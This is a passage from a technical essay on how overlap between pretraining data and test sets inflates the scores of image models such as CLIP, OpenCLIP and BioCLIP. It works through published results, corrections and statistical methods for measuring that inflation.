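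They also ran a control that the earlier work on images lacked, testing some methods with hand-designed motion features, which involve no pretraining. With these features, accuracy was almost the same on TruZe as on random splits, but with features from the Kinetics-trained network, it was clearly lower on TruZe. The new test classes were therefore not much harder in themselves, and pretraining on the old ones probably caused the drop.

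### How the Rare Species test was built

Stevens and colleagues tested whether BioCLIP could name species that were missing from TreeOfLife-10M, its biological training data. They started from about 25,000 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists in categories from Near Threatened to Extinct in the Wild. They chose 400 of these with at least 30 images in their Encyclopedia of Life data, and removed those species from TreeOfLife-10M. The resulting test, Rare Species, has 30 images of each species, or 12,000 in total. BioCLIP scored 38.0% zero-shot, where random guessing would give 0.25%.

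Removing a whole species is stricter than removing only the test images, because it also removes every other photograph of that species. But BioCLIP started from OpenAI's CLIP, which scored 31.8% on the same test before the biological training. Descriptive names could explain some of that score, since a model that recognises spiders is more likely to match a photograph of a "fen raft spider" to its name, even if it has never seen the species. Still, CLIP's web images very probably included many of the 400 species, so "unseen" here means only unseen in TreeOfLife-10M.

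Later training may erase some of that earlier knowledge. Stevens and colleagues also trained a version of the model on iNat21 alone, and it scored 21.3% on Rare Species, 10.5 points below the CLIP weights it started from. The lineage record should include any overlap in the starting weights, but the finished model may no longer get the full benefit of it.

The other way to do well on Rare Species is through relatives. BioCLIP learned from names that list every rank from kingdom to species, so that it could place an unfamiliar species near others in its genus or family. According to the column counts in *rare species*, the 400 species belong to 316 genera and 202 families. Suppose a model always identifies the right genus and then guesses among the test species in it. If genus $g$ has $n_g$ of the $N$ test species and there are $G$ genera, its expected accuracy is

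$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{G} n_g\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}=\frac{G}{N}=\frac{316}{400}=79\%.$$

The same calculation for families gives 202/400, or about 51%. A model could therefore score far above BioCLIP's 38% without being able to tell any species from its close relatives. Most of the test measures whether a model can place an animal in its genus, and other members of that genus may have been in the training data. Recording the closest relative for each of the 400 species would allow separate scores for species with a known genus, species with only a known family, and species with neither, which would be more informative than the single average.

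### What BioCLIP 2's higher score can show

BioCLIP 2 scored 76.8% on Rare Species, but Gu and colleagues don't state that they withheld the 400 species from training. They removed test images by hash, which would leave other photographs of the same species in the training data. The score therefore doesn't establish that the ability to recognise unseen species has doubled.

Those photographs were probably in BioCLIP 2's training data. Each of the 400 species had at least 30 images in the Encyclopedia of Life, also one of BioCLIP 2's sources. Gu and colleagues credit the large gains on Rare Species and two other tests to broader coverage of species and image types. They also report that TreeOfLife-200M covers 77.1% of the species in IUCN's threatened categories. That figure can't show whether the 400 test species were included, because leaving them out would have lowered it by less than one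 point.

Looking up the 400 test species names in the TreeOfLife-200M catalogue would settle whether the pretraining data included those species. Imageomics' *Dataset Card for TreeOfLife-200M* lists the catalogue file as the dataset's training split, and the catalogue gives a scientific name for each image that has one. Anyone can reconcile the 400 names with TaxonoPy and count the matching rows. Until someone publishes those counts, the entry for class overlap should be "probable, unconfirmed".

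The scores themselves contain a clue. Gu and colleagues also tested the models with one or five labelled photographs of each species. In these tests, the classifier ignores names. It averages the embeddings of the labelled photographs for each species and assigns every other picture to the nearest average. All figures are accuracies in percent on Rare Species:

| Model | 400 species withheld? | Name only | One photograph | Five photographs |
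|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L, LAION-2B) | No | 35.2 | 34.3 | 53.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 47.6 | 38.8 | 57.8 |
| BioCLIP | From TreeOfLife-10M | 37.1 | 44.9 | 65.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | Not stated | 76.8 | 59.5 | 77.2 |

(BioCLIP's 37.1% comes from a new run by Gu and colleagues, slightly below the original 38.0%.)

BioCLIP identified species less accurately from their names alone than from one labelled photograph per species, while BioCLIP 2 did about as well from names as from five photographs. This would be expected if BioCLIP 2 had learned the names of these species and BioCLIP had not. BioCLIP 2's lead over BioCLIP shrinks from 39.7 points in the zero-shot test to 11.5 with five photographs per species, so much of the zero-shot gap comes from how well each model links names to appearances.

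Genus recognition alone could explain part of this pattern. A model that always identified the genus and guessed the species within it would score 79%, slightly above BioCLIP 2's 76.8%. But to reach 76.8% this way, a model would have to identify the genus about 97% of the time. BioCLIP 2 more plausibly could recognize many of the species themselves.

Even so, seeing the species can't account for the whole gap between the two models. BioCLIP 2 uses a larger image encoder, ViT-L where BioCLIP has ViT-B, and it started from CLIP weights trained on LAION-2B instead of OpenAI's. Gu and colleagues trained the larger model on TreeOfLife-10M, the collection from which the 400 species are missing, and this allows a rough division:

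| Change | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger encoder and different starting weights | 37.1 | 46.1 | 9.0 |
| Replay of LAION-2B images during training | 46.1 | 47.2 | 1.1 |
| TreeOfLife-200M in place of TreeOfLife-10M | 47.2 | 76.8 | 29.6 |

About a quarter of the gap therefore remains when the biological data stay the same. In another version of the training, which passed both kinds of image through the same final layer, replay lowered the score from 46.1% to 44.8%, so the 1.1 points from replay do not measure renewed exposure to the species.

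The remaining 29.6 points come from a change of dataset that altered several things at once. TreeOfLife-200M has cleaner names, more kinds of images, and about twice as many distinct classifications as TreeOfLife-10M, so more of the 400 species have close relatives in it. BioCLIP 2 was also trained on about six times as many views of biological images (30 passes over 214 million images, compared with 100 passes over 10.4 million).

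Results on other tests are mixed. On Fungi, a test of 25 Danish species, BioCLIP 2 scored 42.9 points higher than BioCLIP. This gain was larger than the one on Rare Species, although nobody had deliberately withheld any of the fungi, so a large gain can occur without a withheld species list. But TreeOfLife-10M may have lacked some of those fungi anyway, since the newer collection has almost four times as many kinds. On NABirds, a test of North American birds that TreeOfLife-10M very probably covered well, the larger model improved by only 3.7 points when it trained on the newer collection, compared with 29.6 points on Rare Species. This difference suggests that first exposure to the species helped substantially on Rare Species, but it doesn't show by how much.

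Getting that figure would require retraining BioCLIP 2 on TreeOfLife-200M without the 400 species and changing nothing else. Another experiment would take less compute, because Gu and colleagues already trained a model on a random 10 million images from TreeOfLife-200M and published its results on other tasks. Its score on Rare Species could be compared with the 47.2% from TreeOfLife-10M, with the amount of data and the model size roughly constant. The lookup would still be needed to find out how many of the 400 species were in the random sample.

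SigLIP's 47.6% calls for the same caution, because the model was trained on WebLI, a web collection that nobody filtered to remove the 400 species. SigLIP also did better with names than with one photograph per species, which is consistent with it having learned many of the names. Its 10.5-point lead over BioCLIP therefore doesn't show that a generalist model is better at identifying unfamiliar species. SigLIP also has a larger encoder than BioCLIP. The ViT-L model trained on TreeOfLife-10M is closer in size to SigLIP and scored almost the same, 47.2%, with the species withheld from its biological data. But that model started from LAION-2B weights, so its earlier training may also have included many of them.

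### The same species under another name

A model can know a species by one name and fail when a tester uses another. Stevens and colleagues measured this by training models on a million images from TreeOfLife-10M with different kinds of name, then testing each one on Rare Species. The "full" names in the last column list all seven ranks and add the common name. Accuracies are in percent:

| Names used in training | Tested with common names | Tested with scientific names | Tested with full names |
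|---|---|---|---|
| Common only | 24.9 | 9.5 | 21.0 |
| Scientific only | 11.0 | 22.3 | 8.0 |
| Random mixture | 26.1 | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| Random mixture, all of TreeOfLife-10M | 31.6 | 30.1 | 38.0 |

The model trained on common names scored 24.9% when the test used common names and 9.5% when it used scientific names for the same species in the same photographs. The model trained on scientific names did worse when the test used common names.

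The kind of name matters even for species that were absent from the training data, probably because names carry information about relatives. A model that has learned "wolf spider" and "jumping spider" can infer that a "fen raft spider" is a spider, but *Dolomedes plantarius* is of little use to it unless it has learned the genus name *Dolomedes*. The starting weights probably also contribute, since Stevens and colleagues expect common names to be far more frequent than Latin ones in CLIP's web data.

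A low score under scientific names is weak evidence that a species was absent from pretraining, because the pretraining data may have included it under a common name. A match in the training labels may also be of little help to the model if the test uses a different kind of name. The record should therefore include the kind of name as well as the closest relative.

The choice of names also affects comparisons between models. Stevens and colleagues tested CLIP with common names, which gave its best results, and BioCLIP with full names. BioCLIP scored 38.0% and CLIP 31.8%. When both models were given common names, BioCLIP scored 31.6%, so its zero-shot lead depended on the fuller names. Its biological training also helped when no names were involved. With one labelled photograph per species, BioCLIP scored 44.9% and OpenAI's CLIP 28.5%.

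Testing each model with its preferred names is reasonable for deciding which one a biologist should use, since a biologist can look up the full classification. It is less suitable for judging which model has learned more about how unfamiliar species look, because one model receives more information about each class. A paper can address both questions by reporting every model's accuracy with common, scientific and full names.

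## Measuring how much the overlap raises the score

Once a search has separated the copies in a test from the clean images, the tester can score the model on each group and work out how much the copies add to its overall accuracy. If $s$ is the share of test images with a copy in the pretraining data, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=s\,A_{\text{copy}}+(1-s)\,A_{\text{clean}}$$

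Subtracting $A_{\text{clean}}$ from both sides gives the inflation:

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=s\,(A_{\text{copy}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

A large advantage on a few images raises the overall score very little. If 2% of CUB's test photographs had copies in the pretraining data, and a model was 30 points more accurate on those than on the rest, the overlap would raise its score by only 0.6 points.

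The share of test images that overlap also limits how much the score can be inflated. Woo and colleagues confirmed copies of 15 test images, or 0.06% of the set. Even if a model got all 15 right only because of the overlap, its score on the full set would rise by just 0.06 percentage points. Removing the images was therefore almost guaranteed to leave the scores nearly unchanged, as Woo and colleagues found, and this result doesn't show whether the model remembered them.

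Inflation can be much larger when copies are common. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, studied classifiers that identify malicious programs from pictures of their bytes. In the MalNet-Tiny benchmark, 36.2% of the test images had an exact or near copy in the training split, and the classifier was about 22 points more accurate on those images. Multiplying these two figures gives an estimated inflation of about 8 points in the overall score.

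### CLIP's overlap analysis in 2021

Radford and colleagues measured how much overlap raised CLIP's scores on 35 datasets. For each dataset, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the closest matches, and chose a similarity threshold that kept false matches rare. They used the threshold to define three sets: All (the full test set), Overlap (images above the threshold) and Clean (images below it). They scored one CLIP model on each set and reported the score on All minus the score on Clean.

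"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, found no overlap in nine datasets. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Overall accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and the largest rise was 0.6 points, on the bird benchmark Birdsnap.

Because the Overlap sets were often small, Radford and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the differences. If the model got $k$ of $n$ overlapping images right, the p-value is the probability of getting at least that many right at the clean accuracy:

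$$p=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}A_{\text{clean}}^{\,j}\,(1-A_{\text{clean}})^{n-j}$$

Only two of the seven larger shifts were still significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

Dividing the inflation by the overlap share gives the accuracy gap between overlapping and clean images. On Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped, the gap was about 5 points. On Country211, which asks where a photograph was taken, 21.5% overlapped but the inflation was only 0.2 points, so the gap was about 1 point. Radford and colleagues found that the captions of the Country211 copies often didn't mention the location, so a model could train on those pictures many times without learning where they were taken.

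Other developers found similarly small effects. *Reversible Column Networks* (2022) reports about 1,200 exact and near copies of test images in a web-crawled training set. Training with them raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which the paper attributes to the copies not having true labels. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) found that near copies barely affected its results.

On the video dataset Kinetics-700, CLIP appeared to score about 20 points lower on overlapping items than on clean ones. Many of the overlapping items were completely black frames from transitions between scenes, which the detector had matched to other black frames. These frames show no action to classify, so removing them made the Clean set easier than the full set, and All minus Clean came out negative. If CLIP had memorized real copies among the overlapping items, the black frames could have hidden the benefit.

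### OpenCLIP on copied ImageNet images

Ramos and colleagues report much larger gaps. They scored a LAION-trained OpenCLIP model on ImageNet's validation set, using the copies they had found in LAION-400M. The model received no ImageNet training examples for the task, so its accuracy was zero-shot in CLIP's sense, but it had already seen the copied images.

| Part of the validation set | Images | Accuracy (%) |
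|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 50,000 | 54.18 |
| Exact copies | 271 | 60.15 |
| Without exact copies | 49,729 | 54.15 |
| Near copies | 2,281 | 67.65 |
| Without near copies | 47,719 | 53.54 |

The published table repeats 2,281 as the number of images in the last row, which must be a misprint. Two groups of that size would average 60.6%, not 54.18%. The accuracies are consistent with 47,719 images, which is 50,000 minus 2,281.

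With that correction, the identity holds:

- For exact copies, 0.542% × (60.15 − 54.15) = 0.03 points, which equals 54.18 − 54.15.
- For near copies, 4.562% × (67.65 − 53.54) = 0.64 points, which equals 54.18 − 53.54.

Ramos and colleagues call the effect of leakage pronounced, while Radford and colleagues found little effect. Much of the disagreement is about which number to emphasise. The 14-point gap on near copies is large, but the resulting 0.64-point inflation is almost the same as CLIP's on Birdsnap. Inflation of that size can still change the order of two models with similar scores.

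The exact-copy result is also much less certain than the near-copy result. The standard error of an accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ images is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

For the 271 exact copies, the standard error is 3.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 66%. The lower end is close to the accuracy on the remaining images. The model got 163 exact copies right where about 147 would be expected, and the test used for CLIP gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for 35 datasets. For the 2,281 near copies, the standard error is 1.0 point, so chance can't explain a 14-point gap.

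These standard errors assume that the images are independent, but similar images may not be. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. A model is likely to get many of them right or wrong together, so a group with many such images contains less information than its size suggests.

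Someone testing on CUB with 134 copies, as in the earlier invented example, would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. They would need about 400 copies for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

### Whether copied images are simply easier

Even if the gap is too large to be due to chance, training on the copies may not have caused it. Pictures that people repost may be clearer than average or show more familiar things, which would make them easier to classify. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), a study of language models, describes comparisons with a clean subset as correlational for this reason.

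Let $A^{*}_{\text{copy}}$ be the accuracy the same model would have had on the copied images if it had never trained on them. The inflation then has two parts:

$$s\,(A_{\text{copy}}-A_{\text{clean}})=s\,(A_{\text{copy}}-A^{*}_{\text{copy}})+s\,(A^{*}_{\text{copy}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

The first term on the right is the effect of exposure. The second is the difference in difficulty between copied and clean images, which can be positive or negative. The Kinetics-700 result is an extreme negative case.

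Because LAION's compilers filtered pairs by CLIP similarity, the copied images would probably be easier than average for another CLIP-style model, producing a positive difference even if that model had never trained on them.

The results for exact and near copies also suggest a difference in difficulty. The 2,281 images probably include the 271 exact copies, because the near-copy group in a companion table is the size of both kinds combined. If so, accuracy on the other 2,010 near copies was about 68.7%, 8.5 points higher than on the exact copies. This difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. If memorization were the whole explanation, exact copies should help at least as much as altered ones.

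Ramos and colleagues included random control groups of the same sizes, 271 and 2,281 images, on which the model scored 53.51% and 54.84%. These scores show how the model does on a typical group of each size, but they don't control for difficulty, because the copied images may be easier or harder than average. The random groups also give a noisier comparison than the clean subset, which has tens of thousands of images.

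Wang and colleagues criticised CLIP's analysis for assuming that overlapping images came from the same distribution as the rest of the test. They took two tests and removed the images that resembled ones in YFCC100M. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have artificial textures. They take this as evidence that CLIP benefited from overlap on the photographs. However, removing matched images also changes how hard each test is, so their comparison has the same problem. Scoring their ImageNet-trained models on the reduced tests would help separate the effect of overlap from the change in difficulty.

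Differences between classes are fairly easy to correct. Larson and Leach reweighted accuracy on clean images to match the mix of classes among the copied ones:

$$A_{\text{clean}}^{w}=\sum_k \frac{n_{\text{copy},k}}{n_{\text{copy}}}\,A_{\text{clean},k}$$

Here $k$ is a class, $n_{\text{copy},k}$ is its number of copied images, and $A_{\text{clean},k}$ is the accuracy on its clean images. If indigo buntings made up a tenth of the copied images in CUB, their clean accuracy would get a tenth of the weight in the reweighted clean score. A class must have both copied and clean images to be included.

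After this correction, large gaps remained in several of the malware benchmarks, including 32.9 points (95% interval ±4.5) in MOTIF and 20.8 points (±1.2) in a random split of MalNet-Tiny. In two others, Malimg and Dumpware10, the intervals included zero. Reweighting is a sensible first step for CUB, but a test photo of an indigo bunting that also appears in the pretraining data may still be sharper than one that doesn't.

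### Comparing with a model that did not see the copies

A stronger correction uses a second model that never trained on the copied images. The tester scores both models on the same two groups and compares their gaps:

$$\hat{\delta}=(A^{E}_{\text{copy}}-A^{E}_{\text{clean}})-(A^{U}_{\text{copy}}-A^{U}_{\text{clean}})$$

$E$ marks the exposed model and $U$ the unexposed one. If the copied images are easier for both models by the same amount, that difference cancels, and $\hat{\delta}$ estimates the advantage due to exposure. Multiplying $\hat{\delta}$ by $s$ gives the part of the inflation that exposure caused.

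Suppose an unexposed model was 9 points more accurate on Ramos and colleagues' near copies than on the other images. Exposure would then explain about 5 points of OpenCLIP's 14-point gap, and the estimated inflation would fall from 0.64 points to 0.23. The 9-point figure is hypothetical because Ramos and colleagues did not report this comparison.

To get a standard error, the tester subtracts the unexposed model's result on each image (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the exposed model's. The average of these differences over the copies, minus their average over the clean images, is $\hat{\delta}$. If the differences have variances $v_{\text{copy}}$ and $v_{\text{clean}}$,

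$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{\delta})=\sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{copy}}}{n_{\text{copy}}}+\frac{v_{\text{clean}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}}$$

An early study, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), trained image networks on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images that includes near copies of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (11%). After further training on ImageNet, the network pretrained on JFT-300M scored 79.2% on the full validation set and 79.3% with the copied images removed. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 77.5% on both. Neither network did noticeably better on the copied images, although rounding could hide a gap of nearly a point.

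About a fifth of the COCO test images had near copies in JFT. Removing those test images lowered a JFT-trained detector's average precision from 57.1 to 56.8, while an ImageNet-trained detector stayed at 54.0. This is consistent with a small benefit from seeing the copies in training, but the study doesn't report error margins.

#### Finding a suitable unexposed model

A suitable unexposed model can be hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 language models and 11 benchmarks, and found that none of the models predated 9 of the benchmarks. A larger group of 69 models added only a few unexposed ones, which were old and weak. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, the sign of the estimated effect depended on how the questions were averaged. The estimate became stable only when the exposed and unexposed models had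 similar ability.

A strong model may score 95% on easy photographs and 85% on ordinary ones, while a weak model scores 60% and 30%. The strong model's gap is smaller partly because its score has less room to rise, so subtracting the weak model's gap from it would hide a real benefit from exposure to the test images.

Ramos and colleagues' searches are a practical starting point for ImageNet. In CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, the researchers found exact copies of fewer than 1% of the images in each benchmark they searched for. A CLIP-style model trained only on CC3M could serve as the unexposed model if the tester first drops any test image with a copy in CC3M. This model would be much weaker than one trained on LAION, so using several models of different strengths would be better.

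*ConStat* (2024) uses reference models' scores on two benchmarks to predict a language model's score on one from its score on the other, and treats a score well above the prediction as a sign of exposure. For copied photographs, the clean images could be the reference test and the copies the suspect benchmark. A model that did better on the copies than its clean score predicted would probably have benefited from having seen them. If some reference models had also seen the copies, the method would tend to understate the effect.

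*Excess Separability* (2026) instead matches the test items themselves. It measures a question's difficulty by the share of reference models that answer it correctly, then resamples the exposed and unexposed questions so that both groups have the same mix of difficulties. A tester could do this with photographs, but would need enough clean images that are as easy as the copied ones.

The closest comparison is between two models whose training differs only in the copies of test data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs of language models. One model in each pair was trained on benchmark questions repeated between 1 and 256 times, and the other was not trained on them. The second model's score on a question could therefore stand in for the missing $A^{*}_{\text{copy}}$.

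In simulations by Wei and colleagues, dropping the exposed questions recovered the score the model would have had without exposure, as long as exposure was unrelated to difficulty. If the exposed questions were harder than average, the remaining questions were too easy and the corrected score stayed too high. Dropping copied photographs that are easier than average would make the corrected score too low. Wei and colleagues had more success when they kept every question and replaced the answers a model had probably memorised with a prediction of whether it would have got them right without exposure.

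### When copies lower the score

Copies can also make a model look worse. Ramos and colleagues compared ImageNet's own training and validation sets and found 789 exact copies, of which 778 (98.61%) had a different label in each set. They then scored two networks trained on the ImageNet labels:

| Part of the validation set | Images | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 50,000 | 80.37 | 82.83 |
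| Without exact copies | 49,211 | 81.18 | 83.65 |
| Exact copies | 789 | 30.16 | 31.69 |
| Exact copies with a different label | 778 | 29.18 | 30.72 |
| Exact copies with the same label | 11 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

For ResNet-50, the identity gives 1.578% × (30.16 − 81.18), or −0.81 points, so the score is higher without the copies.

Two other counts of exact copies gave similar totals. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found 831 training images that were copies of validation images, and Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images with copies in training. In both counts, the training and validation copies always had different labels. Perhaps ImageNet's builders removed most duplicates within each class but not duplicates across classes.

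Ramos and colleagues conclude that the networks memorised the training labels. This may be partly true, but an image that ended up in two classes is probably ambiguous. It may show both a desk and a computer, for example, but only one of those labels counts as correct. Such an image would be difficult even for a network that had never trained on it.

Results from Kisel and colleagues allow a rough check. They scored OpenCLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's labels, and EfficientNetV2, which had. Working backwards from their accuracies with and without the 797 copied images gives the last column:

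| Model | Whole set (%) | Without the copies (%) | On the copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 84.61 | 85.27 | About 44 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.56 | 86.51 | About 27 |

OpenCLIP was about 41 points less accurate on the copies than on the other images, and EfficientNetV2 was about 60 points less accurate. The copied images therefore seem to be hard or ambiguous, and training on the conflicting labels may account for roughly 18 points of EfficientNetV2's deficit and only about 10 of ResNet-50's 51 points. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in other ways and OpenCLIP may have seen some of the same pictures on the web with captions. A more direct test would count how often a network predicted the label it had been given for the image in training.

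This ambiguity might also help explain why OpenCLIP did worse on exact copies in LAION than on near copies. A picture that is common on the web is more likely to have entered ImageNet twice, under different names. Nobody has reported how many of the 271 exact copies are also among these 797 images.

The 11 copies with matching labels are too few to show memorisation. A network that was right 81% of the time would get all 11 right about one time in ten. Including near copies raises the number of images with matching labels to 812, and ResNet-50 scored 96.1% on these. That is clearly above its usual accuracy, but measuring how much of the difference came from training on similar pictures would require comparison with a network trained without them.

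### Finding captions for copied photographs

Ramos and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP on retrieval, where the model has to find the caption that belongs to a photograph. They drew 200 photographs at a time from Flickr30k and ranked the same 31,783 captions for each one. They repeated this ten times for each group. The table gives the mean percentage of photographs for which the right caption came first or was in the top ten, with standard deviations across the draws:

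| Photographs | Right caption first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies in LAION | 45.55 ± 1.19 | 79.20 ± 0.67 |
| Without an exact copy | 36.00 ± 3.14 | 66.15 ± 2.96 |
| Near copies in LAION | 34.90 ± 2.07 | 68.25 ± 2.12 |
| Without a near copy | 33.05 ± 3.56 | 63.75 ± 2.15 |

Exact copies had a 9.6-point advantage in how often the correct match ranked first, compared with 1.9 points for near copies. This is the reverse of the ImageNet result. One possible explanation is that some exact copies came from web pages that also printed the Flickr30k caption. Checking the text stored with those copies in LAION would show whether those pages did.

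Scores for exact copies varied less between draws, which Ramos and colleagues think is probably because the model was familiar with the images. A simpler explanation is that there were few exact copies to draw from. The paper's overlap rates imply about 230 in Flickr30k, so each draw of 200 would have contained most of the same photographs. That alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, close to the observed 1.19. Treating the 230 as a sample of such images gives a standard error of about 3.3 points. The advantage is still probably real, but the estimate is less precise than the table suggests.

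The effect on the overall score also depends on the share of copies in the test set. Exact copies make up about 0.7% of Flickr30k, so a 10-point advantage on them would raise the score for the whole dataset by less than 0.1 points.

### Errors in the clean subset

Every calculation so far depends on the clean subset containing no copies. Any copies the search misses stay in that subset, raise $A_{\text{clean}}$, and make the inflation look smaller. If copies are rare and the missed ones help the model as much as the found ones, the measured inflation is about $r$ times its real value, where $r$ is the fraction of copies found. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images.

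False matches distort All minus Clean less than they distort the gap on copies. They shrink the apparent gap, but if they resemble ordinary test images, removing them from the clean subset barely changes its accuracy. All minus Clean is therefore a safer summary when nobody has checked the matches by eye. The black frames in Kinetics-700 caused problems because they were much harder than ordinary images.

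Exposure to some test items can also help with others. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained small language models on the published wording of 60 of 120 arithmetic questions. They measured how much better the models did on that wording than on new versions of the same questions. Training increased this advantage by 2.0 points in one model family (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4) and by 4.3 points in the other, though the second interval included zero.

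Training on 60 of the questions also raised scores on the other 60. In the family with the clearer result, the advantage was 0.5 points smaller on the questions used in training than on the rest. Comparing the two halves would therefore have shown no inflation, even though both scores were inflated. This is limited evidence from small text models, but a model trained on half of CUB's test photographs might likewise learn how the photographs tend to be framed or labelled, and so do better on the other half.

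Wei and colleagues regard such spillover as part of generalisation and don't correct for it. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model names birds in general, but finding out how it would have scored without any of the test photographs requires a comparison with a model trained without them.

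## Finding out whether copies, similar images or frequent concepts drive accuracy

A subset comparison scores one model on two groups of test images, and one group may simply be easier. An experimenter can avoid this problem by removing the suspect images from the training data and training a new model, because both models then take the same test. If $D$ is the training collection, $R$ the suspect images and $R'$ a random set of the same size, the effect of the suspect images on test accuracy $A$ is

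$$\Delta = A(D\setminus R')-A(D\setminus R)$$

where $D\setminus R$ means $D$ without $R$. The random removal matters when $R$ is large, since a model trained on much less data usually does worse anyway. The experimenter can also choose what to remove, such as copies alone, all close lookalikes or every drawing, and find out which removal costs the most accuracy.

The drawback is the computing time. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a small CLIP model, and each training run still took several days on eight A100 data-centre GPUs. To make many runs practical, they first cut LAION-400M to about 200 million images by removing duplicates and very similar pictures. This barely changed average accuracy on six tests (51.1% before, 50.7% after), but it means their experiments can't show what happens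 when a training set holds many copies of one test image.

Retraining also requires the original data, so for OpenAI's CLIP the evidence has to come from similar models trained on public data.

### Removing the closest matches

ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,889 drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Both were hard for networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP models did well on them, possibly because web collections contain many drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training split.

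They measured how close a collection $D$ comes to a test image $t_i$ by its nearest-neighbour similarity,

$$s_i(D)=\max_{x\in D}\,\cos\big(f(t_i),f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is a CLIP image encoder. This is the similarity of the single most similar training image. A LAION-trained CLIP model named 35% of the drawings correctly when the nearest neighbour was remote (a similarity of 0.38) and 69% when LAION held a near duplicate. That is only a correlation, because the copied drawings may also be easier.

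Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed images so that LAION came no closer to the test than ImageNet does:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training split and record the similarity as that test image's limit.
2. Delete every LAION image whose similarity to any test image exceeds that test image's limit.
3. Add ImageNet's training images, captioned "a photo of a" plus the class name, so that both collections have the same nearest-neighbour similarities.
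4. Train CLIP from scratch on the result and score it.

They call the full set of limits the similarity gap. For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a drawing of a goldfish had a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image above 0.6 would go, including other people's goldfish drawings. Accuracies are in percent:

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet validation |
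|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | None | 50.2 | 72.9 | 68.7 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Pruned against all six tests | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, and pruning against ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that one by 3.4 points. These drops are probably real, because both scores stayed within about 0.6 points of their starting values in four other runs, which each removed fewer than 400,000 images.

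Most of the accuracy remained, however. For networks trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on its validation photographs predicts accuracy on the drawings fairly well. The pruned CLIP model scored 68.3% on the photographs. An ImageNet-only network with that score would be expected to get about 14% on the drawings, but the CLIP model got 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's results on these tests, and credit the scale and diversity of the data instead.

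The pruning matched only the nearest neighbour of each test image, so the two datasets still differed greatly in how many images fell just below the similarity limit. By the paper's own count, the LAION data pruned against ImageNet-Sketch still held 8.9 million images whose similarity was at least 90% of the limit, while ImageNet held 131,000. The model trained on the pruned data therefore had about 68 times as many fairly similar training images as an ImageNet model would. The choice of encoder is a smaller concern, because similarities computed with a larger CLIP model ranked the test images in much the same order, though both encoders may have missed some close matches.

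Cruder removals had larger effects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those most like the test images, and accuracy fell much faster than with random deletion. When they instead deleted the 100 million images least like those in six ImageNet-style tests, half the collection, the average score stayed at 50.7%. But deleting images unlike ImageNet's sometimes hurt accuracy on pictures of digits.

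### Removing a whole style

Deleting the training images closest to a test drawing of a goldfish still leaves drawings of cats and teapots in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove all drawings and other renditions. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine texture. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these, ran them over the 200 million images and kept only the images classified with confidence. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions.

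They also cleaned the tests, because several supposedly single-style benchmarks were mixed. ImageNet-R, for instance, included some images that counted as natural. The next table gives average accuracy in percent on the cleaned tests for CLIP models trained on 57 million images each:

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
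| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

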